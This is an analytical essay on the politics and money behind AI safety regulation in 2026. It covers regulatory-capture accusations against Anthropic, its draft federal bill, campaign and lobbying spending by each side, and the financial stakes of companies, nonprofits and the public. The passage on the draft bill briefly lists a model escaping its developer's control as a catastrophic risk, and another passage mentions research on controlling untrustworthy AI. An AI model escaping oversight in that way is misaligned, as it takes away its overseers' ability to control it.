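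Other critics focus on the philanthropists. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, has mapped the organisations working on extinction risk from AI and traced much of their money to a few donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Critics call this network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". They argue that a few rich people fund most of what looks like a broad group of independent experts, and so pay for the same message many times over.

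The funding map helps readers count how many independent sources support a claim. Ten reports from groups with the same funder are weaker evidence than ten from unconnected groups. But the map cannot show that the money changed anyone's views. Donors look for people who agree with them, so the map would look much the same if every researcher on it had formed their views before receiving a grant.

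The economist Bruce Yandle described how the two groups could work together without conspiring. In a 1983 article, he pointed out that both Baptists and bootleggers supported laws closing liquor stores on Sundays. The Baptists thought drinking on Sunday was wrong, and the bootleggers sold more illegal alcohol when the legal shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians who did.

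Marc Andreessen applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast worried campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers. He also suggested that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread alarm about AI is probably a bootlegger. By that standard, the people Andreessen pays to campaign against strict rules would also be bootleggers.

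The charge is most persuasive if everyone at Anthropic is sincere, because a law could suit the company very well without anyone having to lie. Anthropic already tests its models for dangerous abilities and publishes a safety framework. A law that made every developer do the same would cost it little, while a competitor with no such system would have to build one. The law would also encourage customers to care about safety, which is a large part of how Anthropic presents itself. Philanthropists, some of whom had invested in Anthropic, would pay for the research and campaigning that made the law popular. The company's policy staff would then help lawmakers define terms that few other people understand.

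Some of Anthropic's other requests fit this account better than its support for safety testing. In its July statement, Anthropic called for tighter export controls on advanced chips and for measures against "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Anthropic gives national security reasons for both, and plenty of people with no money in AI agree. But Anthropic would clearly profit from both policies, because they would hurt its Chinese competitors, and the measures against distillation would also directly protect its product.

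### Testing the charge on SB 1047

If large AI developers want strict rules to keep out smaller competitors, they should have welcomed SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models costing more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and undergo yearly audits. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if its model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

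| Company or person | Business | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier developer | Opposed |
| Google | Frontier developer | Opposed |
| Meta | Frontier developer and social media company | Opposed |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Venture capital | Opposed |
| Y Combinator | Start-up investor | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
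| Elon Musk | Owner of xAI, a frontier developer | Supported |

Three of the largest developers opposed a bill that would not have applied to their smallest competitors. This is strong evidence against the idea that big AI companies in general want strict rules to keep start-ups out.

OpenAI's and Google's opposition to the bill is weaker evidence about Anthropic. If the bill would have burdened them more than Anthropic, Sacks's theory would explain why they opposed it. But in that case Anthropic should have wanted the bill to stay strict. Instead, it asked lawmakers to drop a proposed new state agency and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had happened. These changes made the bill easier on every large developer. Even after lawmakers accepted many of them, Amodei told Newsom only that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, and that Anthropic was not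 certain of this.

Anthropic therefore behaved like a company that wanted some regulation but did not want it to cost too much. This could reflect a sincere belief in moderate rules or ordinary self-interest, but it does not look like an attempt to burden competitors.

### Who has to obey the rules

The size thresholds in the main frontier bills also weaken Sacks's complaint about start-ups. SB 53 requires companies to publish their safety protocols only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, as 404 Media notes. The House draft from June 2026 used the same figure for its binding requirements on large frontier developers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Anthropic says that transparency rules should apply only to companies building the most powerful models. In October 2025 Amodei said that start-ups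 were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

Most start-ups build products on another company's model, and Anthropic earns more when they do well, which is a good reason to doubt that it wants to crush start-ups in general. Colorado's original AI Act burdened small companies much more than SB 53 does, but Anthropic's campaign money can't explain that law, because the state passed it before Public First existed.

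The thresholds are weaker evidence of whether Anthropic wants an advantage over its real competitors. OpenAI, Google and Meta are all far above $500 million, so Anthropic loses nothing if small companies are exempt. A start-up that hoped to overtake Anthropic would also have to comply once it grew past the threshold, though by then it would have at least $500 million a year to pay for it.

### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

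The most revealing evidence is a draft bill that Anthropic wrote. In October 2026 *Politico* published the confidential draft, which the company had been showing congressional offices. A spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

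CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) describes a bill that would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would have checked developers and their models, and developers could have paid them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department.

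Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared the draft with the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress and found the draft much weaker. Under the draft, evaluators would have needed no licence and could have certified themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The draft would never have allowed the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model.

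To block a model, the department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have given no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, pointed out that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of letting the model go ahead.

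Both bills would have overridden the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic's draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than they are under existing law. Hashim did find some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including those on company security and on AI systems that do AI research.

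The draft is bad evidence for Sacks's theory. A company trying to burden its competitors would want demanding audits and a regulator that could keep adding requirements. This draft had cheap audits and a regulator with little power, and OpenAI and Google would have benefited from both. It fits another kind of regulatory capture much better, in which companies accept a mild law to prevent a stricter one. The two accusations are easy to confuse because both are called regulatory capture, but companies would want a strict law in the first case and a mild one in the second.

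The draft also fits badly with Anthropic's public position. In July, Anthropic had called the framework behind it "the strongest policy proposal from any frontier lab or policymaker to date". By then the draft that became the FRONTIER Act had been public for a month.

Fear of the government may explain part of this. The Trump administration has clashed with Anthropic repeatedly, and Hashim thinks the company was trying to protect itself. A developer that expects officials to punish it for political reasons has a legitimate reason to want a court to decide. That could justify the strict test for blocking a model, but not letting evaluators certify themselves, since a licensed private auditor is no more of a political threat than an unlicensed one.

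### Anthropic's replies

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied within days. He said congressional offices had asked what the company's ideas would look like as a bill, and that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. Some proposals, such as Amodei's for slowing AI development, were too new to have been put into legal language. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it would accept, and that this bill would have been a poor starting point for negotiations.

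Amodei has since asked for considerably more. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes an essay from 30 November in which he warned that large technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. A week later he defended Anthropic's record in a post on X, which the Chinese news report *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (凤凰网, 2026) reproduced in translation. He admitted that Anthropic should not have presented the draft as if it were a complete bill and that its provisions overriding state law were too broad. But he denied that the company had given up on strict regulation, and said it had been pragmatic and sought the toughest rules that could pass at the time.

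He also committed Anthropic to supporting internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, and outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees. The company would support waiting periods to slow AI systems that improve their successors, and a way to delay models with unresolved safety problems. Federal law would mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

Those rules would be expensive for Anthropic, and a waiting period would delay its own models. If Congress passed them, it would be hard to argue that the company wants only mild regulation. But Amodei made the promises after the leak had angered Anthropic's allies and an election had made stricter laws more likely, so they are weak evidence of what the company wanted in September. Anthropic's response to the three main bills in Congress in 2027 will be better evidence, since it can support them, try to strengthen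 them or ask for exceptions.

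## Which side spends more?

Which side spends more depends on the type of spending. In 2026 the two sides spent similar amounts on candidates for Congress. Technology companies spent far more than AI safety groups on lobbying and state elections, while philanthropists worried about AI risk gave large sums for research and training.

### Candidates for Congress

Groups that want stricter AI rules were ahead in spending in June. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a count by the news outlet Transformer of nearly $28 million from these groups and $22 million from groups that want lighter rules. The lead came from one Democratic primary in Manhattan, where the stricter-rules groups spent $19 million and Leading the Future, a lighter-rules group, spent $8 million. Elsewhere, the lighter-rules groups outspent the stricter-rules groups by about $14 million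 to $9 million.

At about the same time, Citation Needed had the sides in the opposite order, with $24.7 million for Leading the Future's network and $20.8 million for Public First's. The counts differ mostly in whom they include. Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker* follows a chosen list of committees with ties to the AI industry, whereas Citation Needed's totals cover only the two networks. Jenkins (2026) reports in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that three committees on the stricter-rules side spent nearly $19 million in Manhattan, including about $13 million from Public First's network. Adding the other $6 million to Public First's total gives almost $27 million, close to Transformer's figure.

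AI super PACs had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats by the end of the campaign, according to the tracker figures that Stan cites. Leading the Future's network spent $37.3 million of that. Citation Needed gives $23.3 million for Public First, but this seems to cover only the primaries. Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries. Leading the Future spent about $27 million of that, since about $10 million of its total went to the general election. The remaining $23 million to $24 million for Public First matches Citation Needed's figure. But Public First Action also announced another $15 million in July to help a dozen Republican members of Congress.

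The stricter-rules side spent at least $29 million, with $23.3 million from Public First and $6 million from other groups in Manhattan. About $12 million of the $79 million total could have come from either side. So the stricter-rules side spent between $29 million and $42 million, and the lighter-rules side between $37 million and $50 million. If most of the unassigned money was Public First's help for Republicans, the two sides spent almost the same amount.

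By August, AI money in state races had passed $20 million, most of it from Meta and Google, according to figures Jenkins takes from the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Jenkins also cites a *New York Times* report that Meta's committees were prepared to spend $65 million. Adding just the $20 million to Leading the Future's total would put the lighter-rules side ahead, even if all the unassigned money in the congressional races came from the other side.

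Some of the state money is hard to assign to either side. Leading the Future pledged $5 million to help Byron Donalds become governor of Florida. Public First also ran ads for him, because he seemed to oppose federal preemption of state AI laws. Meta and Google have many interests in state politics besides AI safety rules.

### Money raised

Leading the Future's network says it has raised more than $140 million. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, which Axios reported included Anthropic's first $20 million but not its second gift. That gift, made in July, brought the total above $100 million. The gap may be smaller, because Leading the Future's total may include the $25 million that the Brockmans never gave. Without that money, the totals would be about $115 million and $100 million.

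The ratio in the public filings is very different. Leading the Future's super PACs reported raising $75.8 million, and Public First's reported $12.9 million, or about a sixth as much. These filings leave out most of Public First's money because it went to the group's nonprofit, so comparing only the super PACs' income makes the stricter-rules side look much less well funded than it is.

Public First's super PACs also appear to have spent $10 million more than they raised. This is probably because super PACs can report donations much later than large ad purchases.

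A group with more money does not necessarily spend more. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, according to Stan. The group spent none of that money on ads in 2026, though it can use it in the next election, and politicians know the money is there.

### Federal lobbying

Technology companies spend far more on lobbying than AI safety groups do. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026), from the news division of a government watchdog, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 22 percent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 percent more than a year earlier.

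The Center for AI Safety Action Fund spent $310,000 on lobbying in all of 2025, about what Meta spends in five days. One advocate, who describes the fund as the biggest AI safety 501(c)(4), compares its spending with the more than $100 million that 11 large technology companies spent on federal lobbying that year. The comparison leaves out other safety groups that lobby, but even if safety groups together had spent ten times as much as the fund, the companies would still have spent over 30 times more.

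Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* uses another measure, the income Washington lobbyists received for AI-related work. It came to almost $130 million in 2025. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending, and some of the biggest increases came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sources disagree even about individual companies' spending. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, while the amounts in *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) add up to $4.4 million. One possible reason is that a company's own lobbying report already includes what it pays outside firms, so adding the firms' reports would count that money twice.

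Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Some of the companies that lobby favour more oversight, and the claim is plainly wrong for elections.

### Grants and European lobbying

The side that wants stricter rules has the most money in philanthropy. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave nearly $40 million to MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, about $37 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, and about $26 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. These three grants alone exceed what all the AI super PACs spent on Congress.

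But very little of this money can go into politics. All three recipients are 501(c)(3) charities, which can't take part in election campaigns and can do only a limited amount of lobbying. Coefficient Giving also funds policy research, and in 2024 it gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which does lobby Congress. Its public list covers only featured grants, so it doesn't show the total for policy work. Any total would also depend on whether technical research counts as policy work, since lawmakers often rely on the people who do it.

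Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying the European Union. That was about a third more than two years earlier, and it covered all digital issues, including AI, competition and privacy. In the EU's lobbying register, companies report their lobbying costs but noncommercial groups report their whole budgets, so there is no comparable figure for safety groups.

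### The channels side by side

| Channel | Date | Lighter-rules side | Stricter-rules side | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional races, all groups | June 2026 | $22 million | Nearly $28 million | Transformer's count, in Rogelberg |
| Congressional races, main networks | Mid-2026 | $24.7 million | $20.8 million | Citation Needed |
| Congressional races, all groups | November 2026 | $37–50 million | $29–42 million | Calculated from Citation Needed, Jenkins and Stan |
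| State races | August 2026 | Over $20 million, mostly Meta and Google | No total | Jenkins |
| Money raised, super PAC filings | 2025–26 | $75.8 million | $12.9 million | Citation Needed |
| Money raised, announced | By July 2026 | Over $140 million | Over $100 million | Jenkins and Axios |
| Federal lobbying | 2025 | Over $100 million (11 technology companies) | $310,000 (one nonprofit) | An advocate's comparison |
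| Federal lobbying | Third quarter of 2026 | Meta $5.9 million; OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic $7.5 million | No total; Anthropic could count here | Gold and POGO |
| Philanthropic grants | 2025 | No total | About $100 million in three grants, none mainly for policy | Coefficient Giving's grant list |
| EU lobbying | 2025 | €151 million (whole digital industry) | No total | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl |

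### Why do published totals disagree?

Published totals for AI money in the 2026 elections range from about $50 million to more than $237 million, but counts of what the groups spent agree fairly well. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) reports more than $54 million by 12 June, and Jenkins gives $55.5 million for federal races by August. The November figure of $79 million is higher mainly because the campaign had run longer. Michigan Public's figure for spending by Public First's committees is only $16.6 million, probably because its report came out the day before the Manhattan primary.

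Totals for money raised vary much more:

- $107 million by August, from Jenkins, for AI committees active in federal races
- over $180 million by September, from the Campaign Legal Center
- over $190 million by April, from Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026)
- over $237 million by June, from the Tech Oversight Project.

The Campaign Legal Center's total includes gifts to both nonprofits and super PACs, from donors on both sides. It is about $100 million higher than the $79 million that super PACs spent on congressional races. Of that gap, $40 million is Anthropic's money, none of which could go into elections, and another $20 million is money Leading the Future hasn't spent. The remaining $40 million or so could have gone to state races, nonprofit advertising and running costs.

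Issue One, which campaigns for limits on political money, says technology companies put $190 million into super PACs. But AI committees in federal races had raised only $107 million by August, so the $190 million must include other money, such as funds for nonprofits or state committees, or pledges. The Tech Oversight Project's *653 million in campaign contributions* repeats Issue One's figure, making that figure look better established than it is.

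Transfers between committees can also inflate a total. Americans for Financial Reform's *Big Tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* avoids this by listing transfers separately from money raised. American Mission, for example, had raised $250,000 itself and received $10 million in transfers.

Promises are an even bigger problem. Including Innovation Council Action's unfulfilled promise of $100 million would more than double the $79 million.

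Some headline totals combine industries. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together. Cryptocurrency groups spent $170 million of that, which leaves about $80 million for AI. This matches the $79 million figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because White also runs the tracker that produced that figure.

### How much of the lobbying is about AI rules?

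Companies' lobbying reports do not break down spending by subject. OpenAI and Anthropic told Congress that they had lobbied on cybersecurity, copyright, cloud computing and defence procurement, according to Stan. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) also lists export controls and AI safety standards among Anthropic's lobbying subjects. Meta and Google have lobbied for years on privacy, competition and children's safety. Most company lobbying is therefore probably not about AI safety rules, and it would be wrong to count all of it as spending against those rules.

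The companies still outspend the nonprofits by a wide margin. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's $310,000 equals about 0.3 percent of what the 11 companies spent on lobbying. Even if all safety groups together spent ten times as much as the Fund, they would match the companies' spending on AI safety rules only if those rules took up about 3 percent of the companies' lobbying.

### Which side is Anthropic on?

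Anthropic funds the campaign for stricter rules, but its draft bill was mild, and on subjects such as copyright its interests are probably close to OpenAI's. The table below therefore shows the two sides' spending with Anthropic counted on the stricter-rules side, on neither side, and with the other companies. The lighter-rules side comes first in each comparison.

| Where Anthropic counts | Congressional races, June 2026 | Money raised, announced | Federal lobbying, first half of 2026 |
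|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter-rules side | $22 million to $28 million | $140 million to $100 million | $30.8 million to $3.7 million |
| Neither side | $22 million to $25 million | $140 million to $60 million | $30.8 million to $0.16 million |
| With the other companies | $25 million to $25 million | $180 million to $60 million | $34.4 million to $0.16 million |

For congressional races, the table moves only the $3.15 million that Dario Amodei and five Anthropic employees gave personally, while for money raised it moves Anthropic's $40 million. The lobbying figures cover Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and come from the Tech Oversight Project's list for the first quarter and from Stan and Axios for the second. They are calculated as if the Center for AI Safety Action Fund lobbied at the same rate as in 2025 and no other safety group lobbied.

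The choice of which side to count Anthropic on matters most for lobbying. If Anthropic is counted on the side favoring stricter rules, the other companies outspent that side by about 8 to 1. The ratio is about 220 to 1 if Anthropic is counted with the other companies, and about 17 to 1 if its lobbying is split equally between the two sides.

Counting Anthropic's $40 million with the other companies' money makes sense when measuring how much AI companies put into politics, which is the Campaign Legal Center's main concern. It makes much less sense when comparing what each side can spend on its campaign, because Public First Action uses that money to argue for stricter rules. Lobbying is harder to assign to a side, since Anthropic decides what its lobbyists ask for and can change it from one bill to the next.

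Even the ratio of 8 to 1 may be far too high for lobbying on AI rules alone. Suppose the other five companies spent 10 percent of their lobbying money on AI rules, always asking for lighter ones, and Anthropic spent half of its lobbying money asking for stricter ones. The lighter-rules side would have spent $3.1 million and the stricter-rules side $1.9 million. These shares are invented, and the companies' reports do not give the real ones.

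## Which side has more money at stake?

The companies that would have to obey strict AI rules have far more money at stake than the nonprofits campaigning for those rules. Comparing the two sides as a whole is harder, because Anthropic, which is worth more than OpenAI, funds the side that wants stricter rules and could gain or lose money depending on the rule.

### The puzzle of small political budgets

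Political spending is a poor measure of a party's stake, meaning how much a given rule would change its wealth, because even very large political gifts are tiny compared with the value of the companies involved. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) gives OpenAI's target valuation as $1.25 trillion. A law that cut that value by 1 percent would cost OpenAI's owners $12.5 billion, about 160 times the $76 million that named donors gave to Leading the Future's network. For those owners alone, a $76 million campaign would pay for itself if it made such a law about 0.6 percentage points less likely. If political spending works even slightly, they should apparently be spending much more.

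Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder examined this puzzle in "Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?" (2003). According to Wikisum's student notes on the paper, they concluded that people give to campaigns for the satisfaction of giving, as football fans buy season tickets, rather than as an investment. If so, the amount donors give depends on how rich they are and how much they care, and is a poor measure of what a law would cost them.

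The paper came out seven years before the court decisions that allowed super PACs, so it describes a system in which nobody could give a campaign committee $12.5 million. But its answer still fits some of the giving on AI. The Anthropic employees who gave to Public First PAC could not have expected to recover their money through a higher share price. Greg Brockman stopped giving after his gifts had become a distraction for his staff, a concern unrelated to their financial return.

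Companies may also spend little because they doubt the money will change the law, fear annoying voters, or hope a competitor will pay. A company with an enormous stake could therefore spend almost nothing. A philanthropist could spend a lot without owning any shares in AI.

### A worked example

Suppose a new rule would lower the value of a $900 billion company by 1 percent, costing its owners $9 billion. A nonprofit with a yearly budget of $20 million has campaigned for the rule. Once the rule passes, donors decide the problem is solved, and the nonprofit loses half its budget, or $10 million. The company's owners have 900 times as much at stake.

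That ratio is too high because it compares a company's value, which reflects all the future profits investors expect, with $10 million, which is one year of the nonprofit's income. If the nonprofit lost $10 million every year from then on, the loss would be worth about $200 million today at an interest rate of 5 percent, and the ratio would fall to 45 to 1.

The ratio also depends on the rule. If the rule only required the company to publish safety reports, at a cost of $10 million a year, its owners would lose $200 million by the same arithmetic, the same amount as the nonprofit.

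A rule that hurt the company's rivals more than it hurt the company could raise the company's value, and a gain of 0.1 percent would be worth $900 million to its owners.

| Effect of the rule | Company's stake | Nonprofit's stake | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loses 1% of its value, nonprofit loses one year's $10 million | –$9 billion | –$10 million | 900 to 1 |
| Company loses 1% of its value, nonprofit loses $10 million every year | –$9 billion | –$200 million | 45 to 1 |
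| Each loses $10 million every year | –$200 million | –$200 million | 1 to 1 |
| Company gains 0.1% of its value, nonprofit loses $10 million every year | +$900 million | –$200 million | 4.5 to 1 |

The nonprofit loses money in every row, even though it got the rule it wanted. It benefits financially from continued concern about the issue, which isn't the same as benefiting from the law's passage. But a new law might bring it work, such as advising the regulator, so it's also uncertain whether the nonprofit would gain or lose money overall.

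### What the companies are worth

Real companies are now larger than the one in the example. In September the Campaign Legal Center said OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion. Anthropic went public in November, and Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026) reports that it was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading.

| Company | Business | Value, late 2026 | 1% of value |
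|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | $3.8 trillion | $38 billion |
| Nvidia | Chips | $3.6 trillion | $36 billion |
| SpaceX | Rockets, and owner of xAI | $1.95 trillion | $19.5 billion |
| Anthropic | Frontier developer | $1.75 trillion | $17.5 billion |
| OpenAI | Frontier developer | $1.25 trillion (target) | $12.5 billion |

The last column shows what a 1 percent change would be worth, not what any bill would cost. A duty to report safety incidents would hardly affect Nvidia, and xAI is only part of SpaceX. OpenAI's figure is less certain than the others because its shares don't trade publicly. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) describes one part of a funding round that was still going on in December. OpenAI had been aiming for a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, but lowered its target when investors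 showed less interest than it expected.

Economists sometimes estimate a company's stake by watching how its share price moves when a bill suddenly becomes more or less likely to pass. Anthropic's listing makes this possible for a large company that does little except develop AI, but the price may be too volatile for the method to work well. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that people had been talking about a $2 trillion valuation only weeks earlier. Nine days later the shares opened at a price that valued the company at about $2 trillion, then lost roughly $250 billion of that by the close. A rule that changed Anthropic's value by 1 percent would have moved it a fourteenth as much as that day's fall.

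### What do AI rules cost to obey?

Published estimates of what it costs to comply with real laws are mostly small next to these valuations. In its 2021 impact assessment for the EU's AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical €170,000 high-risk system. A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, found that a company with no quality management system might have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, and about €71,000 a year running it. The same law can therefore cost a company many times more if it doesn't already have such a system, which is the serious part of the "Little Tech" complaint.

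Small costs add up when a law covers many businesses. Economists working for California's attorney general estimated in 2019 that companies would spend up to $55 billion to initially comply with the state's consumer privacy law. Like Colorado's original AI Act, that law covers ordinary businesses as well as technology companies, though it isn't about AI. The frontier laws apply to only a few developers.

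The direct cost of existing state laws is close to trivial for those developers. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gulf News, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

A delay would cost much more than a fine. Anthropic's revenue works out to about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would increase that by 10 percent and a regulator took a month to approve it, Anthropic would lose about $570 million in sales, though it would also save the cost of serving those customers. The lost sales would be hundreds of times the largest fine for a single violation of SB 53, but only 0.03 percent of the company's value.

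So a rule would have to be fairly severe to cause a 1 percent loss, unless the delay also let competitors overtake Anthropic. Investors are paying for the profits they expect Anthropic to make years from now, which depend on it remaining one of the leading developers. A rule that held back American developers but not Chinese ones could cost far more than the lost sales.

### Would strict rules make Anthropic richer or poorer?

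Anthropic probably has the largest financial stake on the side favoring stricter rules, even if those rules would barely affect its value. A 0.1 percent change in that value is $1.75 billion, roughly 17 times what Public First Action had announced raising by July. But nobody outside the company can be sure whether a given rule would raise or lower its value.

Anthropic's filing for its share sale points mostly to losses from the rules it advocates. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that these rules could raise the company's compliance burdens or "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". This deserves more weight than a press release because a company can get into legal trouble for hiding risks from investors. But the warning comes from the part of the filing where companies list everything that might go wrong. They have little reason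 to mention there that a rule might also help them, so the lack of any listed gain is weak evidence that there would be none.

The filing also warns that regulators have used Anthropic's disclosures as a basis for closer scrutiny, and could make stricter demands of the company than of "less transparent competitors". A law that forced every developer to disclose the same things would remove that disadvantage at little cost to Anthropic.

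A law that made every developer pause would reduce what they all earn from new models during the pause, but a developer that paused alone could also lose customers to its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, which would make a long pause expensive even if its rivals had to pause too.

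The comparison between the sides depends heavily on whether regulation would raise or lower Anthropic's value. Suppose a rule would cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent, so that its owners lost $12.5 billion. If the same rule raised Anthropic's value by 0.1 percent, OpenAI's owners would lose about seven times what Anthropic's owners gained. If it also cut Anthropic's value by 1 percent, the two companies' owners would lose $30 billion in total, and Anthropic, the main corporate funder of the stricter-rules side, would be funding a campaign that made it poorer. Anthropic's record on particular bills doesn't show it trying to burden competitors, and it gives no firm basis for choosing between these cases.

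The two sides' financial interests overlap. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), Amazon and Google were together due to own more than a quarter of Anthropic after the share sale. At the first day's closing price, their holdings would be worth about $260 billion and $240 billion respectively. Google helped fund the technology industry's spending on California's legislature, but it also owns a large share of Anthropic, the other side's biggest donor. If a rule moved $10 billion of value from Google's own AI business to Anthropic, Google would get back about $1.4 billion through its shares.

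These holdings generally carry no votes, so Amazon and Google can't simply order Anthropic to change its politics. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial interest in the company can elect most of its directors. But the founders control 50.1 percent of the ordinary votes, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. This structure lets Anthropic support a rule that would cost it money but doesn't require it to.

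### Salaries, shares and reputations

What a rule would cost the people who make a company's decisions can differ greatly from what it would cost the company. Anthropic's share sale made thousands of its employees millionaires. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day. An employee who had $5 million in shares and sold 10 percent would still have $4.5 million in shares, and would lose $45,000 if a rule lowered the price by 1 percent.

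A researcher at an AI safety nonprofit who earns $150,000 a year would lose $75,000 if interest in AI safety faded and it took six months to find another job. That is more than the Anthropic employee would lose, and it would probably hurt more. The companies' stakes are much larger than the nonprofits' mainly because a few people and funds own so much of the companies. A founder who owned 1 percent of Anthropic would have $17.5 billion in shares and lose $175 million from the same rule.

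Careers can also depend on the details of a law. If a law requires independent audits, people who know how to test AI models can charge more for their work, whichever side they were on before. Lobbyists may earn the most if the dispute over regulation is never settled.

Donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Ron Conway, who have all invested in Anthropic, may have a financial stake that can't be seen from their gifts. For every $1 billion of shares such a donor still holds, a 1 percent change in their value is worth $10 million.

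Anthropic's share price may matter to the nonprofits too, because some advocates expect the share sale to bring a lot of new money into AI safety work. If shareholders planned to give away shares worth 0.1 percent of the company, a 1 percent fall in the price would reduce those gifts by $17.5 million, almost as much as the yearly budget of the nonprofit in the example. A nonprofit that hoped for some of this money would have a reason to want strict rules in general but dislike any that hurt Anthropic.

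Reputational stakes are harder to measure in money. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 percent. Anthropic's filing lists his reputation among the risks to its business. Marc Andreessen has published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. Either man would find it embarrassing to change his mind, even if he sold all his shares.

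### Why the public pays for so little

The public may have more at stake than any company. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might not have "sufficient capacity" to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If an accident did more damage than the company and its insurers could pay for, other people would bear the rest, because shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. A rule that reduced the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would prevent $10 billion in expected damage, most of it to people who own no AI shares.

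Strict rules would serve only some of the public's interests. People also gain from cheaper services and better medicine, and would lose something if a rule delayed them. Whether or not strict rules would benefit the public overall, ordinary people fund very little of the campaigning on either side.

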